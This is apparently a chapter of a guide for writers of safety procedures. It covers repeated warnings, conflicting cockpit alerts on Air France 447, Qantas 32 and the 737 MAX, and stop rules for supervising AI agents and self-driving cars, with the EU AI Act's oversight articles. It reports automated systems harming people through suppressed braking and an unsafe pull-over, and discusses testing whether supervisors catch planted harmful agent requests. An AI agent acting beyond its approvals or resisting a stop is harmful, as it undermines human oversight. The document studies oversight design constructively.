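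In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of an AI agent let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. This could be habituation. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they may have moved from checking every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. The comparison is harder to interpret because people who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

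To find out whether supervisors catch harmful requests, an organisation has to plant some known harmful ones in a test environment where approving them does no damage. It should record how many the supervisor refuses and how long each decision takes, because someone who approves a 40-line command in one second hasn't read it. The test also needs enough cases, because a supervisor who misses 14 per cent of harmful requests would still catch all of 20 planted ones about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Planted requests must also be rare and varied enough that supervisors don't learn to recognise them.

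### When to repeat a warning

HPOG recommends printing safety warnings both in a precautions section at the start of the procedure and above the steps they apply to. The opening section explains what can happen and why, and the later warnings serve as reminders. HPOG also recommends limiting the opening section to important health and safety matters, because too much obvious information weakens the important messages.

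The best argument for repeating a warning is that many readers don't start at the beginning of a procedure. A branch may send them straight to step 12, or they may take over from another shift, so they will miss a warning that appears only on page one or above step 4. Even someone who read the warning may have forgotten it after an hour's work.

The argument for printing a warning only once is that most readers see every copy, learn that the warning boxes contain nothing new, and then skip the one that does. Each copy also has to be kept up to date. Evidence from clinics and phones makes it reasonable to worry that readers will skip warnings, but none of the experiments on written procedures compared printing a warning once with printing it twice. Any rule for repeating warnings therefore rests partly on analogy.

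A workable rule is to print the warning above every step that exposes the reader to the hazard, unless everyone who reaches that step has just read it and the hazard hasn't changed. "Just read" should mean on the same page, with no wait, handover or cross-reference in between. Applied to a longer version of the washing-machine procedure, the rule gives these results for the warning that water behind the filter can scald:

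| Step | How the reader gets there | Print the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Open the filter. | From step 3 | Yes. This is the first exposure. |
| 5. Pull the filter out over the tray. | From step 4, seconds later | No. |
| 9. After the hot test wash, open the filter again. | From step 8, or from the procedure for a machine that will not drain | Yes. The water is hot again, and some readers never saw step 4. |

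The repeated warning at step 9 should include what is new: "The test wash has reheated the water behind the filter." That gives readers who remember step 4 a reason to read the warning.

The opening section then needs only the hazards present throughout the work and those that people must prepare for before they start, such as hazards that require special gloves or a second person. To check this, a writer can list every point where a reader might start the procedure and trace each route to the dangerous steps, looking for routes with no warning. If the same warning appears five times on one route, the writer should probably rearrange the work to group the dangerous steps, or ask an engineer to remove the hazard.

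A machine should keep repeating an urgent alert until someone responds, and eventually call someone else if nobody does. Once a supervisor has considered an alert and dismissed it, the machine should not repeat it until the facts change or the decision expires. The same approach suits an AI agent's permission requests. A user who has let the agent run tests in one folder shouldn't have to approve every later test there, but the agent should ask again before it runs a different command, touches another folder or sends data outside. The new request should begin with what has changed since the last approval.

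## Conflicting alerts in automated aircraft, 2009–2026

The operators at Milford Haven had hundreds of alarms to sort, but even five or six can cause trouble for an airline crew if they all come from one fault and each has a different procedure. The pilots then have to choose a procedure before they know what is wrong, while the aircraft's automatic systems may be acting on bad data from the same fault.

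### How one sensor sets off several alerts

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The Boeing 737 measures this angle with a vane on each side of the nose. Several systems use the result, including the computers that correct the speed and altitude readings. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which the left vane of a 737 MAX read far too high. One false angle could lead to all of the following:

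| What the crew notices | Why a false angle causes it | The procedure it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The stick shaker starts | A computer calculates that the wing is close to stalling | Stall recovery: lower the nose |
| IAS DISAGREE | The left airspeed is wrong and no longer matches the right | Airspeed Unreliable: hold a known nose angle and thrust, then look for a display to trust |
| ALT DISAGREE | The left altitude is wrong too | ALT DISAGREE: find out which altitude is right |
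| FEEL DIFF PRESS | Pressures no longer match in the system that sets how heavy the control column feels | A separate short procedure |
| The trim wheel turns and the nose drops | An automatic system lowers the nose because the angle seems too high | Runaway Stabilizer: hold the column and cut off the electric trim |

None of these alerts refers to the vane. Boeing had designed one that did, AOA DISAGREE, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. The procedures also conflict, because Stall recovery has the pilot lower the nose, while Runaway Stabilizer has the pilot stop it from dropping.

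### A stall alert that stopped at the wrong time

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The Airbus A330 has three separate systems for calculating speed and rejects one that differs too much from the other two. This protects against a single bad probe, but not against ice that blocks several at once.

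According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The early messages listed the systems that had dropped out but not the airspeed readings that had caused this. One of the two copilots in the cockpit still recognised the problem, saying "We've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He then read out the messages in no clear order, and the crew never started the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

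The pilot flying had meanwhile raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and approached a stall. From then on, the stall alert behaved like this:

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Pilot's action | Wing | Stall alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 seconds | Nose up | Close to stalling | Starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | Nose up | Stalled, at an angle above 40 degrees | Stops |
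| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | Nose down | Still stalled, but the angle is falling | Starts again |

The stall alert stopped because the computers ignored the angle of attack whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The rule makes sense on the ground, where too little air may flow past a vane to hold it in line. But this stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below the limit in flight. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the readings became valid and the alert returned. To a pilot judging by the sound, it seemed that pushing forward caused the stall and pulling back stopped it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

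Air France and the pilots' union SNPL argued publicly that the stall alert would have confused the crew. An unnamed source at Airbus told FlightGlobal that "the stall was obvious", pointing to the 54 seconds of continuous sound. Both claims have some support, but they concern different parts of the flight. The alert was correct and steady during those 54 seconds, and about 15 seconds in, all three displayed airspeeds agreed again. Fixing the 60-knot rule would not have helped at that stage, because the crew didn't respond even to a steady, correct alert, but it could have helped later, when the pilot did push the stick forward.

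The BEA also recommended a dedicated visual stall alert. AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) explains that the speed scale that might have shown the stall had disappeared from the display, and that the pilots had experienced very few stalls in training.

### Fifty minutes of messages

The crew of Qantas flight 32 faced more damage and more messages, but had much more time. On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc in the second engine of their Airbus A380 burst as they climbed through 7,000 feet out of Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and many of its systems. Messages began to fill the aircraft's monitoring display, ECAM, which shows faults and the steps for dealing with them.

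The crew had trouble finishing even the first procedure on the display, which was to set the overheated engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire message appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message came back and the 30 seconds began again. The crew shut the engine down and tried twice to discharge each of the two fire extinguisher bottles, but never received confirmation that either had worked.

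The captain and his colleagues considered returning at once, but the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle while they worked through the messages. They asked air traffic control to keep them within 30 nautical miles of the airport. They estimated that they would need half an hour, but the first round of procedures took about 50 minutes, according to the Australian accident report, the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The crew landed safely an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed and stopped about 150 metres before the end of the runway.

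The crew did not follow every instruction on the display. Several messages concerned the fuel system, and they chose not to transfer any more fuel because they did not know whether the pipes and tanks were intact. The second officer had walked through the cabin and seen, through a window, fuel pouring from the left wing, a leak that the display could not show even though it could list failed valves.

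Three extra pilots were on board, including the second officer. The ATSB believed that a normal crew of two would probably have responded in much the same way, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. It thought the delay was unlikely to have affected safety because the procedures required the crew to finish certain tasks before landing. That reason is weak because requiring a crew to stay in the air doesn't make it safe to do so.

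Working through the whole queue was reasonable on this flight because the crew stayed near a runway and often checked whether they still had enough fuel, but it would be a poor general rule. None of the fires in the Canadian review after Swissair 111 would have left a crew 50 minutes to work through messages. A procedure for a long queue therefore needs a continuous step, such as "Every five minutes, check control and fuel. IF either is getting worse, THEN leave the messages and land."

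### The 737 MAX: three crews and the same fault

The larger engines of the 737 MAX tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moves the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

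As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading from one sensor passed a limit, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, this cycle could continue indefinitely.

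Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the events followed in this order:

1. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker started. The left speed and altitude readings were lower than the right ones.
2. The crew retracted the flaps. The stabilizer trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it up again.
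3. About five seconds later, the automatic trim repeated the movement, and the crew countered it again.
4. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS can't operate with the flaps out.
5. They retracted the flaps. Over the next six minutes, the automatic trim acted more than 20 times, and the crew countered it each time.
6. They did not fully counter the last few movements. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

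At step 4, the crew had found a way to stop the trim, presumably without knowing it. Boeing had left its description of MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so nothing in it connected the flaps with the trim.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The left angle-of-attack vane read 59 degrees higher than the right, which was correct. Soon after liftoff the stick shaker started, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and a general "Master Caution" alert came on. After the flaps were retracted, the automatic trim function MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly corrected it. He fully countered a second movement, but the nose was still too low because of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the switches on the control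 wheel that could have brought the nose up easily, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had probably reconnected the trim. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before, with the same fault, and landed at their destination.

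| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the vanes | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Stick shaker and disagreeing displays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cutout switches | Used, reversed, then used for the rest of the flight | No recorded use | Apparently used, then reversed |
| Procedures completed | Airspeed Unreliable, ALT DISAGREE, Runaway Stabilizer | None reported by the NTSB | None reported by the NTSB |

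The surviving crew countered several trim movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, which none of the alerts had indicated. The captain ran a reversible test by moving the trim switches to CUTOUT and then back to NORMAL. The problem returned almost immediately, which confirmed the diagnosis, so he cut the trim off for good and the crew turned the trim wheel by hand.

Three flights are too few to separate skill from help and luck, so it would be unfair to conclude that the other two crews only had to do the same. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit on 28 October and reportedly helped with the diagnosis. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but the nose was already trimmed low and the aircraft was gaining speed, which makes the trim wheel harder to turn by hand.

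The captain of the surviving crew told an engineer about the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light. He didn't record the continuous stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches, which would have been the most useful information for the next crew. A procedure that involves disconnecting an automatic system should end with a step to report the disconnection and the reason for it.

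### The test that left out the alerts

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. Its engineers put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The simulation did not include a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no disagreeing airspeed or altitude readings. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever the cause.

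Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault, trim against it immediately and follow any memorised procedure. It concluded that they would treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, so it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have required stronger protection in the design. In 2016, after extending what MCAS could do at low speed, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the rating.

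The word "continuous" in the Runaway Stabilizer procedure of the time caused a further problem. The procedure applied when the stabilizer moved continuously without a command, but MCAS moved it for up to 10 seconds, paused when the pilots responded, and started again. The trim wheels of a 737 also turn by themselves in an ordinary climb. A crew could therefore reasonably decide that the entry condition had not been met.

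The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly accounted for the effect of several alerts on the pilots' response. This conclusion rests on preliminary accident reports and the pilots' actions, which can't prove what they were thinking. Sumwalt (2019), the board's chairman, was more definite in his US Senate testimony, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, where he said that the pilots were uncertain how to rank the alerts. Either way, the test was flawed, because giving a pilot only the symptom listed at the top of a procedure can show that the procedure is possible to carry out, but not that a crew would choose it from among five.

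### How much the crew contributed

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and blamed the accident on uncommanded inputs from MCAS. American investigators agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. The engines had stayed near takeoff power as the aircraft accelerated. The Americans also noted that Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration had issued instructions for this fault four months before the accident, after the Lion Air crash.

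According to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023), the NTSB complained that it had no chance to comment on the final version of Ethiopia's report, although international rules require one. AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report* records a similar complaint from the BEA, which had asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some participants considered the pilots' performance an even greater factor in the accident sequence than the design mistakes.

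*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigative report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA.

Boeing had assumed that trained pilots would handle this fault, but two of the three crews that faced it lost the aircraft. This makes it hard to argue that the pilots mattered more than the design. A report still needs to include the crew's actions. Whoever writes the next procedure needs to know that the pilots cut off the trim while the nose was low and left the thrust high, because both mistakes show steps that the procedure can improve.

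### Ranking alerts and hiding the less important ones

Since 2011, American rules for large aircraft have sorted alerts by how quickly the crew must act. The highest level requires an immediate response, the next requires immediate attention and a later response, and the lowest may require no action. Alerts must also be clear enough for crews to understand them and work out what to do when several appear together. According to FAA guidance, procedures normally define the correct action, so procedure writers are partly responsible for how crews handle several alerts at once.

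The FAA exempted the 737 MAX from parts of the newer rule. The plane was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the agency first certified in 1967.

Ranking the alerts would not have been enough on these flights. A stall alert should rank high because a stalled aircraft falls. The stall on flight 447 was real, and the crew should have put that alert first. On the MAX flights, the stick shaker gave a false stall warning, and a crew that put it first would have lowered the nose while MCAS was already pushing it down. A fixed ranking would give both alerts the same priority, so the display also has to show whether independent measurements support the alert.

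Another approach is to show the original fault and hide the alerts that follow from it. That would shorten the list if the software identified the original fault correctly. With two vanes, a computer can detect that they disagree but can't determine from them alone which is wrong. With three sensors, it can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, but ice on flight 447 made three speed systems unreliable at the same time. The 60-knot rule on that aircraft also suppressed the stall alert because the data looked unreliable, so the alert was silent when the wing was most deeply stalled. A message that the alert was unavailable would have been safer than silence.

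Damaged aircraft also give true alerts. As Qantas 32 came in to land, two alerts indicated that it was flying with too little energy, and the captain added thrust each time. Airbus later analysed the alerts and found both genuine. The display had also reported that the protections against flying too slowly were lost, when only one was. Pilots or software that dismissed alerts because so much else had failed would have ignored two correct ones.

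The NTSB asked the FAA to set standards for displays that help crews find the most important action, and then to require such displays. It also wanted better ways to test manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. After flight 447, the BEA had asked European regulators to study a dedicated alert that would make that kind of fault easier to understand. That request was closed in February 2019, with the response rated "partially adequate".

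In December 2020, Congress passed a law that adopted part of the American request. It requires new designs certified from the end of 2022 to have alerting systems that separate the levels of alert and help the crew decide which action comes first. The remaining versions of the MAX were not ready by the deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted designs already under review. In exchange, it required MAX aircraft to have a calculated angle of attack, as a check on the two vanes, and a way to turn off the stick shaker when it activates falsely. Airlines must add these to existing aircraft within three years of the FAA's certification of the 737-10, the largest version.

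The calculated angle gives the computer a third value to compare, and turning off the stick shaker removes a distraction that lasted throughout the 28 October flight. When European authorities cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, they allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker, but the FAA did not. A crew could silence a true alert by mistake, so the procedure should require them to compare the readings on the two sides first.

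### One procedure for a group of alerts

A writer can make a combination of alerts the entry condition for one procedure, so that the crew doesn't have to choose among five. The FAA tried a version of this in its emergency directive of 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. The directive listed the signs that a false angle-of-attack reading could produce. If the stabilizer trimmed the nose down and one or more of those signs appeared, the crew was to perform the Runaway Stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight.

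The directive was an improvement because a crew could now recognise the group. But it again put an essential action in the explanatory text, which mentioned only as a possibility that the pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting off the trim.

When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it replaced these instructions. The revised Runaway Stabilizer procedure has a numbered step for reducing the column forces with the electric trim before using the cutout switches. The entry condition now covers movement that is continuous or inappropriate for the flight conditions, so intermittent movement can also count. The FAA also required changes to other procedures, including Airspeed Unreliable and those for conflicting readings of speed, altitude or angle of attack.

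Boeing also changed MCAS so that it compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, does not act if they differ too much, and acts only once each time the angle rises. These changes probably do more for safety than any of the new wording, because one bad vane can no longer cause repeated trim movements that the crew has to fight.

A grouped procedure for the original aircraft might have had the following structure. It is an illustration for writers and not an instruction for pilots:

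- **Entry condition.** The stick shaker is on and the two sides show different speeds or altitudes.
- **Step 1.** Set the nose angle and thrust listed for this stage of the flight.
- **Step 2.** Compare the left, right and standby displays. IF they support the stall alert, THEN go to the stall recovery procedure and do not return.
- **Step 3.** Until landing, IF the stabilizer moves without a command, THEN use the electric trim until the column feels light, set both cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.
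- **Step 4.** Use the displays that agree, and land at the nearest suitable airport.

Step 1 comes from Airspeed Unreliable and step 3 from Runaway Stabilizer. A crew that completed only one of those procedures would have failed either to reduce the excess thrust or to stop the trim.

The structure still has weaknesses. Pilots would have to memorize step 3, because the stabilizer may move while they are still comparing displays in step 2. The procedure also covers only one group of alerts. Writers can prepare for faults that engineers have traced through the aircraft, but a bursting turbine can damage systems in combinations nobody has listed.

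### Which instruction wins

For combinations that no procedure covers, crews need an order of priority that doesn't depend on the names of the alerts. Nuclear crews already have one in their ranked safety functions. An equivalent for pilots could look like this:

1. Control the nose angle and thrust, using instruments that do not depend on the suspect sensor.
2. If an automatic system is working against you, undo its effect and disconnect it.
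3. Obey a stall alert unless at least two independent readings contradict it.
4. Deal with the remaining messages in the order on the display, and stop if control, fuel or fire becomes more urgent.

On flight 447, the horizon display still showed the nose well above its normal cruising position, and the plane was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. Those readings supported the stall alert, so the third rule would have required the pilot to keep the nose down even when the alert stopped and restarted. On the MAX flights, the right-side readings contradicted the captain's stick shaker, and the second rule would have applied as soon as the trim moved again. Under these rules, the Qantas crew would have acted roughly as they did.

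The rules fit these accidents partly because hindsight shows which readings to trust. A pilot has seconds to decide whether two displays are independent, and may not know that the displays share a probe or a computer. Engineers would have to determine beforehand which displays are independent and print the list of usable instruments beside the first rule. A simulator test should then give crews a failed sensor, with every alert it causes, without telling them which procedure they are practising.

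## Deciding when to stop an AI system, 2018–2026

Pilots who disconnect a faulty automatic system can usually fly on without it, but people who supervise an AI system often can only let the whole system run or halt it. They may have a few seconds to decide, as in a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, or several weeks, as at the AI company OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In both cases the system kept running until it had done harm, but for quite different reasons.

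### The parts of a stop rule

A stop rule has five parts: the stop condition, a person with the authority to act on it, the action, the safe state and the restart condition. Suppose an AI agent pays refunds for an online shop. Its stop rule might look like this:

- **Stop condition.** The agent has paid the same refund twice.
- **Authority.** The person on duty stops the payments without asking anyone first.
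- **Action.** Press "Pause payments".
- **Safe state.** No new payment leaves the account, and unpaid refunds stay in the queue.
- **Restart condition.** A second person has found the cause, and the agent has processed yesterday's refunds in a test copy without a duplicate.

A stop condition such as "if the agent behaves unexpectedly" would be as vague as "unmanageable" was in the smoke template. The writer also has to decide beforehand who has the authority to stop the system. Supervisors who must phone a manager first have to wait for a response before every stop, and they may put off calling at night.

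On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes Uber's rule for supervising its test cars.

| Part | Uber's test cars in March 2018 |
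|---|---|
| Stop condition | A collision is about to happen. The supervisor judges this by watching the road. |
| Authority | The supervisor, alone in the car |
| Action | Brake, steer, accelerate or push down a red knob |
| Safe state | Manual control, at whatever speed the car is going |
| Restart condition | The car is on a mapped route, in permitted weather. |

The supervisor knew who had to act and how, but the stop condition required her to recognise, without help, that the car was about to hit something. The safety of the "safe state" also depended on her being ready to drive.

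### The time budget

A writer can split Sherry and Bashatah's comparison of the time needed with the time left into smaller parts:

noticing + reading + deciding + acting + halting < time until the harm

Supervisors notice a problem sooner if there is an alert, read the display faster if it is plain, decide faster if the stop condition is precise, and act faster if the stop button is within reach. The time the system then takes to halt depends on the machine, and no procedure can shorten it.

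The recordings from Tempe make it possible to fill in the figures:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The supervisor looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the woman but classes her as a vehicle. |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, 243 feet away from her. |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and holds back its brakes for one second. |
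| About 1 | The supervisor looks up. |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The supervisor begins to steer. |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 miles an hour under full braking. Even an attentive driver might not have seen the woman before the end of the curve, because drivers in a curve rarely look outside their own lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time from there by applying full braking within 1.9 seconds, which had to include noticing her and deciding to brake.

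The calculation slightly understates the time the supervisor had to react. It subtracts the whole braking time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed. At 0.92 g, the deceleration that police measured on that road, the car would have stopped in roughly 73 feet. That leaves 170 feet at full speed, or about 2.6 seconds to react. Earlier in the trip, the same supervisor took manual control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, which would have been too slow at the end of the curve.

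The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to stop the car. An alert one second earlier, when the system first detected the danger, would still have come too late for a person to prevent the collision, though earlier braking could have made it less severe. A louder alert or a better-worded procedure would therefore not have fixed this part of the design.

A machine can act when a person has too little time to react. Volvo had built a collision alert and automatic emergency brake into the car, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles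 an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, a British research centre recreated the situation on a closed track with a dummy and also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed down greatly.

Before writing a stop rule, a writer should work out how much time the supervisor will have to act. If there is little or none, the machine has to stop itself, or someone has to delay the harm, which is often easy with software. If a shop's refund agent makes a payment every ten seconds and the person on duty checks the screen every half hour, 180 wrong payments may go out before anyone notices. If the shop holds each payment for an hour before sending it, the person on duty has a good chance of catching the fault before any money leaves.

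### How likely a fault has to be

Uber's engineers programmed the car to delay braking because they were worried about false alarms. The worry was legitimate, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash. A supervisor has the same problem with any stop rule, because the evidence of a fault is rarely certain and a needless stop has drawbacks.

The two possible mistakes can be weighed as they were for skipping a protective step. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the loss if a real fault runs on. The supervisor should stop when

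(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a needless pause in refunds costs the shop $500 in staff time and complaints, while a real fault left running overnight costs $49,500. The supervisor should stop the system if the chance of a real fault is above 500 / (500 + 49,500), or 1 per cent. If the supervisor thinks the chance is 3 per cent, the expected cost is $485 for stopping and $1,485 for carrying on, so the supervisor should stop even though there is probably nothing wrong.

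The result depends on several assumptions:

- The stop prevents the whole loss.
- A stop costs nothing extra when the fault is real. If it costs $500 in that case too, the threshold becomes *C* / *L*, which is still about 1 per cent here.
- The shop can measure both kinds of harm in the same unit.
- The supervisor can only stop or carry on.
- *p* is a fair estimate.

The fourth assumption often fails, because the supervisor may be able to check first. Whether checking is wise depends on how much time is available. Uber's system had 1.2 seconds and spent one second checking whether the danger was real. That delay would have mattered little if it had had ten seconds.

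The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy because no screen displays *p*. The writer has to estimate it from records and base the rule on something the supervisor can see. Suppose the records show 60 occasions when the agent appeared to pay the same refund twice, and two were real faults. Then *p* is about 3 per cent, and the rule should be to stop every time. The 58 needless stops would have cost $29,000, and the two useful ones would have saved $99,000. Two faults are not much to go on, but the advice would change only if the true figure were less than a third of that estimate.

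A supervisor who follows this rule will stop the agent unnecessarily 29 times for every necessary stop, and may well start to ignore the signal. The writer should therefore also look for a less disruptive stop, such as holding only the suspicious refund while the rest continue. This reduces both *C* and the annoyance.

The formula does not account for who bears the losses. The shop bears the cost of a needless stop, but its customers may bear much of the loss from a fault, so a manager who counts only the company's own losses will set the threshold too high. The imbalance was greater in Uber's case. Other vehicles had run into the back of its self-driving test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier recorded crashes and incidents. The NTSB does not link these to needless braking, but they show that *C* was not zero. If a death counts as 10,000 times worse than such a collision, then even if every false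 alarm caused one, the car should have braked for anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a person in its way.

Uber's system also did not brake hard if its maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, even though a slower impact can mean an injury instead of a death. The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back the brakes may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

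### When the stop itself does harm

The first assumption, that a stop prevents the whole loss, can fail badly. Let *D* be the harm that happens anyway, or that the stop causes, when the fault is real. The threshold then becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L* − *D*).

If the refund agent halts halfway through updating its records, and repairing them costs $30,000, the threshold rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent. If *D* is as large as *L*, the formula never justifies stopping that way, and the writer needs to find another action.

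On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco carried out a stopping action of that kind. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The events were these:

1. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane.
2. The taxi hit her and stopped.
3. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and started the manoeuvre for pulling over.
4. The taxi moved forward about 20 feet with the woman pinned beneath it.

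The woman hit by the Cruise taxi survived with severe injuries, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise maintained that the taxi could not have avoided hitting her, but acknowledged that the software misread the collision and that the car then dragged her. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of an engineering analysis commissioned by General Motors, the car did not detect where the woman was and was wrong about both which part of it had hit her and its own position. Because of these errors, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

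Pulling over is normally sensible for a damaged car, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The designers had planned for this as the safe state, and in most collisions it would have been. But pulling over required the car to move, which was safe only if nobody was underneath. The car's software selected the manoeuvre based on its own assessment of the collision, when there was good reason to doubt the sensors.

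A stop rule should treat "halt" and "move to a better place" as separate actions and state when the second is allowed. For a driverless taxi, the rule might read: "After any collision, stay where you are until a person has confirmed that nobody is under or against the car." This rule needs exceptions for places where staying is more dangerous than moving, such as a railway crossing, and each exception depends on the car locating itself correctly.

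Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can cause problems. An agent that halts while moving files may leave some in the old location and some in the new one. If it halts between sending a payment and recording it, the next person may send the payment again. Undoing its last hour of work may delete something that a colleague has since relied on. "Stop the agent" could mean finishing the current item, freezing in the middle of it, or reversing what the agent has done, so the procedure should specify one. To find out which is safe, the writer can stop the agent at each stage of a task in a test copy of the system and check the results.

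The record of a stop should continue until the system is still. According to Fortune, Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. That was accurate for step 2 but omitted step 4, which anyone deciding whether to let the cars back on the road would need to consider.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these parts a legal duty. It regulates systems according to their use and sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides on loans, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. Two articles of the Act cover the people who supervise these systems. Article 14 applies mostly to providers, who develop the systems, and Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations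 that use them.

The amended law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is failing;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on a machine's output too much;
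- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has produced;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police and border authorities.

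The European Commission's *Article 26*, in its version before the July 2026 amendments, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the July amendments left the core requirements unchanged.

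| Part of the stop rule | What the two articles provide | What the writer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop condition | Reason to think that the system may present a risk | The observations that count as a reason |
| Authority | A competent, trained person with authority and support | Who that is on each shift, and who takes over if they are away |
| Action | A "stop" button or similar procedure; suspending use | Whether the button halts one task or the whole system |
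| Safe state | The system must halt in one | What that state is |
| Restart condition | None | All of it |

A company could comply with the articles' wording on the stop button and still have a poor rule for when to stop the system. "Reason to think" is a legal standard for judging an organisation afterwards, but the person on duty needs a more specific trigger, such as "the same refund twice". The articles also set no time limit for halting, though a provider whose system leaves the supervisor 0.2 seconds to act would have trouble arguing that people can oversee it "effectively".

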